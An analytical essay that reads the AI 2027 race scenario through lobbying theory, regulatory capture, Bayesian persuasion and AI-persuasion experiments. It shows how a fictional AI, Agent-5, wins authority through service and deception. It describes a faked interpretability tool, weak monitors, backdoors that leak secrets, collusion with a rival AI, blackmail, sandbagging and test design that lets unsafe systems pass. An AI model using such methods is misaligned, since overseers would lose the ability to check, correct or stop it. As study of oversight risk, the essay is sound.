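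On the persuasion account, lobbyists change legislators' minds by telling them things they don't know, such as what voters think or what a policy would do. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time providing information. But they mostly lobby their allies, who need the least persuading, and rarely lobby undecided legislators. Lobbyists might talk to allies to counter the other side's arguments, but the leading model of this predicts that they would focus on wavering allies and pay even more attention to undecided legislators. Legislators also have plenty of other sources to help them decide how to vote, so it isn't clear why they would want a lobbyist's long reports.

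Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying usually helps legislators pursue goals they already have, rather than changing those goals. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff for most of them. A lobbyist picks a legislator who already supports the group's cause and provides research, speeches, draft amendments and information about how colleagues will vote. This help lets her do more for the cause. She is still pursuing her own goals, though she may appear to be working for the group.

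This explains why lobbyists concentrate on their allies, why legislators' offices often call lobbyists to ask for help, and why groups without campaign money get meetings. But Hall and Deardorff designed the theory to explain patterns researchers already knew, so its fit with them is fairly weak evidence. It also doesn't explain why lobbyists sometimes fight over undecided votes before a close roll call. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists try to change minds when a legislator has weak preferences, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but they think this combination is uncommon.

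Serlin and You (2026) provide a better test in *Protection by Covariance* by deriving new predictions from the subsidy theory. If lobbying gives a legislator more influence, she can use it for other industries in her district too, including those that don't lobby. In US data from 1989 to 2016, industries did get higher tariffs if they shared districts with large industries that had a lot to gain from lobbying. A large increase in this overlap (two standard deviations) went with a tariff increase equal to 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on the measure. The estimates were similar when the overlap changed only because of redistricting.

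This may also explain a long-standing puzzle, which is that estimates based on the exchange account imply that US policymakers care over seventy times more about general welfare than about contributions when they set tariffs. Those estimates compare industries that lobby with industries that don't, so they would understate the effect of lobbying if lobbying helps both kinds of industry. The study covers only trade policy and infers who lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations, but it is still fairly good evidence that helping allies can change policy without buying votes or changing anyone's mind.

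### How ordinary Agent-5's lobbying is

Agent-5 does all three kinds of lobbying. Its main activity is closest to a subsidy. Officials see it as the best employee they have ever had, one that explains complicated issues better than any human and finds better strategies for achieving their goals than they can. It also trades favours, for example by suggesting that a senator might support its users' agenda if they worked with her on something she wants. An adviser to both sides might even help ensure that such deals are kept, since it could see whether each side had done its part. Agent-5 also produces arguments for trusting it, mostly for people who already believe them.

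The subsidy theory fits Agent-5's relations with the Oversight Committee and the military, because they already want what it offers. The theory applies less easily to Agent-5's opponents in Congress, because Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists won't help their enemies, who would use the help against them. If Agent-5 wrote a hostile senator's speeches on farm policy, she might spend the time she saved on trying to shut it down.

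Agent-5 could reduce this risk by offering help that requires her own staff to work on farm policy too. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, where the recipient has to contribute something to get the money, and they think most lobbying works this way. Such help would draw her effort towards farming, perhaps at the expense of her campaign against AI. But if it saved her enough time, she might still do more of both. In *AI 2027*, officials who refuse Agent-5's help altogether face a different pressure, because rivals who accept it outcompete them.

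Agent-5 could also help officials interfere with regulators. In later work, Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge government agencies' decisions. Legislators usually lack the time and expertise to do this alone, but their challenges can draw attention to matters an agency would rather avoid, and the agency knows that ignoring them could lead to a damaging investigation. An AI adviser could prepare a case against a safety agency for any committee chair who already disliked it.

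Agent-5 differs from an ordinary lobbyist in two important ways. First, it helps senior officials with almost everything, whereas ordinary lobbyists specialise in a few issues and other lobbyists help the legislators on the opposing side. Second, officials don't know what Agent-5 wants, so they can't tell whether it is an ally. Legislators usually do know what a lobbyist's group wants. Hall and Deardorff assume this, and argue that groups reveal their aims through testimony, reports and press releases, and that being caught lying can ruin a lobbyist.

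A subsidy also doesn't change the legislator's goals. It can explain how a general who wants more drones gets them sooner, but not how an adviser comes to decide what the drones are for. For that, Agent-5 needs real authority, which it gets by knowing much more than the officials it helps. Ordinary political skill would therefore plausibly be enough for the story, but only if Agent-5 is also extraordinarily useful. A typical lobbyist with typical knowledge would get more of what his allies already wanted and little else.

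### When service becomes capture

A subsidy can be bad for the public even if every official behaves well, because legislators who sincerely pursue their own goals end up working harder for groups that can afford to help them. Hall and Deardorff write that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised". An investigator looking for capture by service may therefore find no bribes, broken promises or officials who regret what they did.

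Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a more useful standard in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They think people allege capture too readily, often because an industry likes a regulator's decision. Under their standard, anyone alleging capture has to give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

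A regulator who is delighted with an industry's help can meet all of these criteria, and the same should be true of a president with an AI adviser, because none of the criteria depends on whether the officials got what they wanted. The criteria are stricter than the definition of capture used so far, which requires only that officials' decisions reliably serve the adviser's ends, whether or not this harms the public.

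The President's refusal to negotiate in November 2027 is a plausible example of Agent-5's influence, but it is hard to show that Agent-5 caused it. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and the American public mostly supports talks. Public support is a possible measure of the public interest, though voters can be wrong about what is good for them. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them. However, the White House already preferred a larger lead to a treaty in August, before Agent-5 existed, and Chinese overtures led nowhere then either. OpenBrain's leaders also had their own reasons for wanting the race to continue.

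The growth of Agent-5's autonomy is a better candidate. In October 2027 the White House creates the Oversight Committee to tighten its control, but by mid-2028 Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy. This is a clear shift, which Agent-5 wants and works to bring about. Whether it moves away from the public interest depends on the benchmark. In mid-2028 the economy is growing very fast, new medicines arrive every week, and people are happy to let AI replace them at work. Judged by these results, policy serves the public better than before.

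A better test would be whether the government can still stop or replace the system, because results up to 2028 leave out the catastrophic loss that makes deference a mistake. Most people would probably choose to keep that ability over getting the medicines if they thought there was a serious chance of needing it.

Agent-5's intent would be the hardest thing to prove. Readers know it from the narration, but the characters have only circumstantial evidence, such as the way Agent-5 arguably plays down the case for actions against its interests. Benefiting from officials' decisions isn't enough to prove intent, since a loyal adviser would also gain responsibility by doing good work.

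Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. The worked example has a similar threshold at 9B. If bad advice does less harm than that, the official is still better off with the adviser, even though it sometimes gets its way against her interests. If it does more, she would be better off without the adviser, unless she stopped deferring when she couldn't check its advice.

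Capture is easier to tell from good staff work when the adviser and the official want different things. When they want the same thing, a loyal adviser and a hostile one would recommend the same project. Suppose officials could save money by closing half of the adviser's datacentres. A loyal adviser would tell them, and they would close the datacentres if they thought the saving was worth it. If options like this come up regularly but officials never choose one, the adviser has probably captured them, however pleased they are with its work. In the race ending, the clearest decision against Agent-5's interests is the committee's choice to keep the monitoring system when it grants more autonomy. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has completely subverted that system.

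## How an adviser misleads officials, with and without lies

Officials may be glad to let an adviser run their power plants, but few want to lose the ability to switch it off. To get something officials would refuse if they knew the truth, an adviser usually has to rely on their believing something false. It can create that belief by forging evidence, lying, saying true things that mislead, choosing what to report, or controlling which facts anyone discovers. These methods are listed roughly from crude to subtle, and an adviser using the last one may never say anything false.

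### Forged evidence and false statements

Suppose an adviser wants more money for missile defence and gives the Defense Secretary a doctored satellite photograph of a Chinese missile base. This could work even if she distrusts the adviser, because she trusts the photograph. But if she has another source of photographs and the two don't match, she has good evidence that the adviser meant to deceive her, which a mistaken forecast would not give her. Forgery is much safer for an adviser who controls the only source. The fake interpretability tool in *AI 2027* is an example, since officials can't easily see for themselves what Agent-5 is thinking.

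A lie is cheaper than a forgery, but it only works on someone who trusts the speaker. Suppose the Secretary thinks a new missile shield has a 30% chance of working, and will buy it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The adviser tells her that it works. A loyal adviser would say this only if it were true, while a disloyal one would say it regardless. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is disloyal, she should now put the chance that the shield works at

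0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

so she buys it. She would buy it as long as she thought the chance of disloyalty was no more than 3/7, or about 43%. An adviser with a long record of good work can therefore lie to great effect about something she can't check, which is one way that service makes deception easier.

Officials should give no weight to what the adviser says about itself. If the Secretary asks whether it is loyal, the answer gives her no information, because a loyal adviser and a disloyal one will both say yes. A trusting official may be reassured anyway, but to deceive a careful one about itself, the adviser needs other evidence, such as good conduct or a test result.

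### True statements that mislead

People also palter, as the adviser did when it answered the senator's question about its Chinese counterpart. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish this from lying by omission, where someone passively fails to mention a relevant fact. In two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that paltering is common in negotiations and that many negotiators prefer it to lying outright. According to Time magazine, more than 1,750 people took part, and more than half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. Palterers tended to point out that their statements were true, while the people they had misled cared about the false impression.

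These results need some caution because Harvard concluded that one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* covers this paper and lets her colleagues record where the data for each study came from. The exact percentages don't matter much here, though. People who would rather not lie can often mislead others anyway, and an AI that never stated a falsehood could do the same.

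An adviser can also mislead by choosing which true things to report. Suppose a safe system always passes a certain kind of test, while an unsafe one passes 5% of the time by luck. An official thinks a system is 30% likely to be safe, and her adviser truthfully tells her that it has passed such a test. If the adviser ran only one test, the official should now think the system is about 90% likely to be safe. But if the adviser ran twenty independent tests and would have reported any pass, an unsafe system had a 64% chance of passing at least one, so the official should think the system is only 40% likely to be safe.

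The adviser's statement is true in both cases. But if the adviser worded it so that the official would assume there was only one test, and she does, the adviser has deceived her.

### Choosing which test to run

An adviser may be able to sway officials without hiding anything if it can choose the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

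The prosecutor could instead be an adviser that wants more autonomy, and the judge an official who thinks there is a 30% chance that granting it is safe. She thinks granting unsafe autonomy is as bad as refusing safe autonomy, so she approves if she thinks the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. She refuses if there is no test, and approves 30% of the time if a perfect test tells her whether it is safe.

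The adviser does best with a lenient test that passes every safe system and 3/7 of unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, all 30 safe ones pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the official to approve it. She approves 60% of systems, even though she knows that 70% of all systems are unsafe. The adviser can't do better, because if any more unsafe systems passed, a passing system would be less than 50% likely to be safe and she would approve none.

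| Test | How often she approves | Share of approvals that are unsafe | How often she decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Lenient, and she knows it | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Passes everything, but she thinks it is perfect | 100% | 70% | 30% |

The official in the third row knows that the test is lenient, and her estimate of 50% is correct. But the test hasn't helped her, since she would have been right just as often by refusing every time. By the definitions used so far, the adviser hasn't deceived her, because she holds no false belief. The adviser has still doubled its chance of approval compared with a perfect test.

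This advantage depends on the adviser choosing the test, since the official would choose a perfect one if she could. The advantage also shrinks if she is harder to satisfy. If approving an unsafe system would hurt her nine times as much as approving a safe one would help her, she will approve only when she is at least 90% sure the system is safe. The best test for the adviser then passes only one in 21 unsafe systems, and she approves a third of the time.

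In the last row of the table, the adviser has misrepresented the test. The official thinks only safe systems pass, so she approves every time, and she is wrong in 70% of cases. If she saw enough results, she would notice that far too many systems were passing. But she may decide only once or twice whether to give an AI control of something important, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern.

Kamenica (2019) reviews the research that followed and describes its subject as decision makers who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. Officials who rely on AI safety tests are probably somewhere between this case and the one in the last row. They may know that a test is imperfect without knowing how often an unsafe system would pass it.

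An adviser could also affect which tests exist. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 underperforms on the alignment research that might expose it, so a better test may never be built, and then there would be no result to misreport.

### When silence gives an adviser away

Another result in economics is more encouraging for officials. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sceptical listener can force someone to reveal what they know by assuming the worst about whatever that person withholds.

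Suppose an adviser has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. It can show the official the score or withhold it, but can't forge it. If the official assumed that a withheld score was 50, the average, an adviser with a higher score would show it. She would then realise that withheld scores are all below 50 and average 25, so an adviser with a score above 25 would show it too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5, and so on down. In the end, she treats silence as a score of zero, and the adviser can't gain by withholding its score.

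This argument holds only if the official knows that the score exists and can tell that it is genuine. She also has to know which way the adviser wants her to decide, and the adviser has to be able to show her the score without effort or expense. She must also be willing to act on her suspicion.

When only the adviser knows what evidence exists, the official may not know whether there is a score at all. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985. If the official thinks there is only a 50% chance that the adviser has a score, she can't treat silence as a zero, because an adviser without a score would be silent too. The adviser can safely withhold any score below about 41, and she is right to treat silence as a 41. If she were 90% sure that a score existed, the adviser could withhold only scores below 24. She reasons correctly in both cases, but the adviser can still hide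 the worst results.

The other conditions are also doubtful for an adviser like Agent-5. If it runs the tests and stores the results, an official may not be able to tell whether a score is genuine. She also doesn't know what Agent-5 wants, so when it omits something, she can't always tell what the worst explanation would be. If it leaves shipyards out of a report on the navy, it might be hiding that they are too slow or that they are doing fine without it. And an official who assumed the worst about everything an AI didn't mention would have to reject most of its advice, which the President believes would mean losing to China.

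Scepticism should still work when the official makes a narrow request. If she knows that a particular test took place on Tuesday and can check the record, she can infer roughly what the result was from the adviser's refusal to show it.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

In the models above, officials reason perfectly. Experiments with real people suggest that an AI can change minds without much subtlety, mainly by producing a lot of information.

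In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to a particular position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

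The team also fact-checked 466,769 claims and found that about 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups the team could identify, models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of these were inaccurate.

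The evidence suggests that false claims are not more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than a model they told to use information. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. This is only one comparison, though, and the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 points, so it doesn't rule out that a well-chosen lie would help. Like Michael with his bridge, a model that says whatever persuades may also be deceiving people without lying.

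A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against skilled people, including elite debaters, in typed conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

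| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top online workers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. (AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different estimate, which puts its lead over them before coaching at 6.0 points.)

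The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed almost unable to recognise false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

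The AI also raised more real money than professional canvassers did. It got participants to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, while the canvassers got them to give 7 pence more. The AI's lead was 14.7 points, compared with 10.8 in the first version of the study, which Clark summarised in *Import AI 462*.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

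*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)* found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much people chose to give to charity. Most of its 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and the rest acted as advisers. Some of those deciding talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, some with one of the human advisers and some with nobody. They knew whether they were talking to an AI, and ordinary advice may also be weaker than a determined attempt to raise money. AI can change what people do with their money, but it doesn't happen in every conversation.

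### Assistants with hidden aims

An adviser in Agent-5's position would rather not appear to be arguing for anything. Several experiments have tested assistants that seem to be helping while pursuing their own aims.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant and others to one secretly instructed to promote a harmful option. In the financial problems, participants switched towards a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%.

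A third version of the assistant also had a list of psychological tactics, but it did no better than the one with only a hidden aim. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. The problems were imaginary and the sample was small, so the percentages are a poor guide to real decisions. But the model needed only an aim, without any training in manipulation, and that finding does seem to apply to real decisions.

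The experiment closest to an official's work used GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a city mayor and divide funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants then discussed their plans with a liberal, conservative or neutral model and could revise them. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5, while Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

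The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the choices differently. For example, the conservative model's replies focused more on security. Like the doctor's framing of the survival odds, this influence is neither service nor deception. About 54% of participants with a biased model recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them. They warn that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

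In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored. They then let 2,012 frequent readers pick a book to receive, so the choice had a small but real consequence.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
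| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. The chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them openly, but it still sold nearly twice as many as the search engine, and few people noticed what it was doing. An adviser that expects to be around for years might well accept being less persuasive in exchange for being harder to detect. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, although choosing a book is low-stakes, and a reader may not mind that a book is sponsored if it sounds good.

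More detailed warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. The AI was adapted from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how much such agents change people's beliefs in everyday conversations. For some participants, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics as they occurred and explained what hidden incentives they might serve. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective. People who see a "sponsored" label learn only that someone has an interest, whereas these participants also saw how the AI was using its words to serve that interest. An official would have difficulty finding a system that can recognise the tactics of an adviser more capable than itself.

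### Officials with staff

None of these studies tested senior officials. Officials know more than the average participant, usually decide together with others, and have opponents who want to expose their mistakes. This should make them harder to mislead, but it is unclear by how much.

Knowing more about an issue may not help people much in resisting AI persuasion. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were ordinary members of the public, and someone who has worked on arms control for twenty years might be much harder to persuade about missiles.

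Staff could help more if they work independently. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, about 15% of the participants who used the chatbot that hid its intent reported noticing any bias. If five staff members each independently had that chance of noticing, at least one would notice about 55% of the time. But if all five relied on the same summary by the adviser, they might all miss the same thing. An aide who did notice would also have to convince the official, who might weigh one aide's suspicion against years of good results from the adviser.

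Other differences favour the adviser. It matters less that opinions fade if the adviser talks to the official every day. The participants also dealt with a stranger for only a few minutes. None of these experiments tests what happens when an adviser serves someone well for years and then misleads them once.

A much more capable AI may not be much more persuasive in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only about three points to its persuasive effect. A system like Agent-5 would probably gain more influence from its position than from its eloquence. If it decides which tests to run and which reports reach the minister, it also affects what her staff will find when they check its advice.

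## Which route the race ending relies on

At seven points in the race ending, people either give Agent-5 or its successor more power or pass up a chance to stop it. The last column of the table is a judgement about what the officials would have done at each point if they had known the truth, because *AI 2027* doesn't specify this.

| Decision | What officials wanted | What they got | What they falsely believed | Was the false belief needed? |
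|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027: the Oversight Committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Victory over China, profitable products, better power plants | Prototypes at first, great prosperity later, but no victory | That Agent-5's thoughts were harmless | Very probably |
| November 2027: the President turns down a pause with China | To keep America's lead | A longer race | That the leading AI was on America's side | Unclear, because he already preferred a lead to a treaty |
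| December 2027: senior officials start relying on Agent-5's advice | Good advice and an edge over rivals | Both | That it was loyal and would keep their secrets | For the secrets, yes; for everyday advice, often not |
| 2028: Agent-5 goes on public release | Growth without helping terrorists | Both | Perhaps that a narrow safety argument showed Agent-5 to be safe in general | Not for the risk of misuse, but probably for the release as a whole |
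| 2028: the military brings in Agent-5 | Protection from new Chinese weapons | New weapons and an arms race | That the American and Chinese AIs were enemies | Yes |
| 2029: both countries accept a joint successor | Peace | Peace until mid-2030 | That the successor wanted humans to flourish | Yes, for their consent |
| 2030: the successor gets permission to expand into human areas | Money | A few more months of it | That someone had solved alignment | Perhaps, but a refusal might not have stopped it |

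### The evidence arranged for the committee

In November 2027, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure this evidence never appears. Agent-5 also supplies evidence that encourages the committee to trust it. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

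Suppose the committee tests the tool on a small model trained to lie, and the tool catches the lies. The committee could repeat this with a hundred models and become more confident each time. But the tool would fail only on Agent-5, and nobody has another way to find out what Agent-5 is thinking.

Agent-5 lets the humans read all the real code, because showing them false code would carry too high a risk of detection, but they don't understand it. OpenBrain also has its older models monitor Agent-5. But Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent model, so it leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is badly outmatched. Only Agent-4 and Agent-5 know how to build a cheaper, smarter version of Agent-3, and letting them build their own monitor would defeat the purpose of monitoring them.

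According to *AI 2027*, the committee isn't particularly hard to persuade, because it has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. It might have granted Agent-5 the autonomy without seeing the fake tool. But it would probably have refused if a working tool had shown that Agent-5 was plotting against it. Four of its ten members had voted to stop using Agent-4 on much weaker evidence, so two more would have been enough for a majority.

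### The promise of victory

The committee is jubilant because it now expects to beat China. Agent-5 could help with defence research, carry out untraceable cyberattacks and win the arms race decisively.

Agent-5 never fulfills the committee's most important wish, to win the race against China. In early 2028, Agent-5 and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Their two countries continue to arm against each other and then settle for a compromise.

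Agent-5 may not have been lying in November. Its goal includes removing threats to Agent-4, including a rival AI, so it may have meant to defeat China. But if it encouraged American officials to keep expecting a victory after it had an agreement with DeepCent-2, it was deceiving them about itself.

The prosperity is real, but most of it arrives in 2028. When it grants Agent-5 the extra autonomy, the committee has seen mainly prototypes and visualisations, so it is acting on a promise, though it has good reason to think Agent-5 can keep that promise.

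At about the same time, China's General Secretary offers large concessions for a pause. He fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. In response, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Agent-5 isn't in the scene. It is better at company politics than any group of people, so it may have coached the leaders, but *AI 2027* doesn't mention this.

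Their question assumes that "we" includes Agent-5. America is three months ahead of China, but Agent-5, which gives it this lead, works for neither country. If the President had known this, the lead would have been a reason to stop. The General Secretary took misalignment seriously and asked for a pause. This is only weak evidence that knowing the truth would have mattered, because he was losing the race and would have gained from a pause anyway.

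### Advice, favours and possible blackmail

From December 2027, almost every official with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day. Within a few months, losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 does serve these officials, giving them excellent advice and company they enjoy.

Agent-5 also deceives officials about their secrets. Separate groups of its copies handle classified material on extra-secure computers, and OpenBrain has trained them to keep it confidential. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Agent-5 has built in subtle backdoors that let these copies pass crucial secrets to the rest of the collective. Officials would probably not have shared the material with Agent-5 if they had known this.

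The favours are harder to classify. If Agent-5 suggests a deal that gives both a Cabinet member and a senator what they want, it has served them both. But Agent-5 chooses which deals to suggest, so it can pick ones that also help itself. It can do this without either politician believing anything false.

Agent-5 also "arguably" downplays the case for actions against its interests. If an official asked for a balanced assessment and reached a false conclusion because of this, Agent-5 deceived him about the world. *AI 2027* is even less definite about blackmail, which Agent-5 "maybe" uses on an especially stubborn official. Blackmail is coercion, and the story would work without it.

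Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December, but the humans could probably still switch it off. It prefers to wait because it cares much more about reliability than speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach if it started colonising space a few years later, while a failed coup might let humans stop it permanently. It therefore has a good reason to serve officials well while they can still stop it.

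An official who doubted Agent-5's loyalty could still sensibly use its plan for reducing hospital waiting times if he could check the plan. He would have much less reason to tell it military secrets or let it help choose his staff. So Agent-5 could be widely used without deceiving anyone, but it would be much less likely to become a trusted adviser.

### A safety case that is true

In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note, "This one is actually true!", which suggests that Agent-5's other safety cases are false.

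This safety case covers what a terrorist could do with Agent-5, but not what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative. An official could correctly conclude from it that terrorists couldn't misuse the system, and then wrongly conclude that the system is safe. If Agent-5 intended this, it was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. AI 2027 doesn't describe Agent-5's intentions here, so it may only have been answering the question that the officials asked.

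In another note, AI 2027 presents an imagined argument between a sceptic and someone who trusts the AIs. The sceptic points out that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, that these aren't proofs, and that some of their assumptions seem flawed. The other person replies that of course they aren't proofs, that the assumptions seem fine, and that nothing bad has happened so far. But an AI that was biding its time would also have behaved well so far.

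### The claim about Chinese weapons

Later in 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist anything China could build within a few months. Senior officers set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and bring Agent-5 into the military faster.

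*AI 2027* doesn't state whether the claim is true. Both countries have frightening new weapons by 2029, so China may already have been building them. But the Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing, and each country may have started building because its AI said the other already had. In that case the claim would be self-fulfilling, like the adviser's forecast of a bank failure, which came true because the minister acted on it.

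Agent-5 hid its agreement with DeepCent-2 from the generals. If they had known that the two AIs were working together, the Chinese weapons would have been a reason to keep Agent-5 out of the military. Their decision therefore depended on a false belief about Agent-5, even if everything it told them about the weapons was true.

Kokotajlo and Lifland list five examples of what Agent-5 might offer the military. It could supply undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines and small attack drones that spies could smuggle into a country. It could also take on intelligence analysis, espionage, and command and control itself. In every wargame and simulation, Agent-5 shows that it is by far the best strategist America has. If these results are genuine, they give the generals good evidence that it is able to win a war for them, but no evidence that it would choose to.

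### The treaty and the last permission

In 2029, the two countries agree to stop building weapons and to replace both AIs with Consensus-1, a joint successor that is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The AIs proposed this. International monitors watch America replace the chips running Agent-5, and China follows a similar process. The monitors can check which chips are running but not what Consensus-1 wants, and it has inherited the distorted values of the two AIs it replaces.

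The peace is real, because the two AIs didn't want to fight each other. The treaty could even be hard to break, because once most of a country's computers run an AI that is bound to enforce it, that AI will hunt down any hidden datacentres. But the governments would hardly have accepted the treaty if they had known that the AI enforcing it didn't care whether their citizens lived.

It's less clear that a refusal would have saved them. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. If so, the treaty affected the outcome less than the committee's decision two years earlier, although the lie about the treaty is larger.

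By early 2030, Consensus-1 needs land where people live. Pollution from its factories would once have caused resistance, but it easily gets permission to expand because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has completely captured government and the media. Everyone also knows that the AIs could overpower them. Still, people have come to trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery, and this mistaken trust probably makes expansion easier. Three months later, Consensus-1 stops seeking permission and releases its biological weapons.

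### The story without service

Suppose Agent-5 were just as good at deceiving people but useless for anything else. The fake tool would still make its thoughts look harmless, but that wouldn't give the committee a reason to let it run power plants, since a harmless system can still be incompetent. Officials also wouldn't spend hours a day consulting an expensive adviser that gave bad advice.

Agent-5 could try to fake its usefulness, but in the economy people would notice if the promised medicines didn't work or the new factories produced nothing. Faking it would be easier in the military, since a missile shield might not face a real test until a war. Frightened generals might buy useless weapons for years, especially if Agent-5 also ran the simulations that tested them.

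If Agent-5 did no useful work, the story might still include a military fraud, but Agent-5 would have difficulty becoming an adviser to most of the government. The story might not even get that far, because OpenBrain would see its research stall while DeepCent caught up. The race ending would then seem to stop in late 2027.

### The story without deception

Suppose Agent-5 were just as useful, but officials knew that it didn't care about them and that its goal was to gather power for Agent-4. The slowdown ending roughly shows what would happen, because in it the humans discover that Agent-4 has been lying.

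In that ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict each other. The researchers find that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries so it can make the next model loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down even though China is catching up. Kokotajlo and Lifland comment that this would be far more evidence than most people would need.

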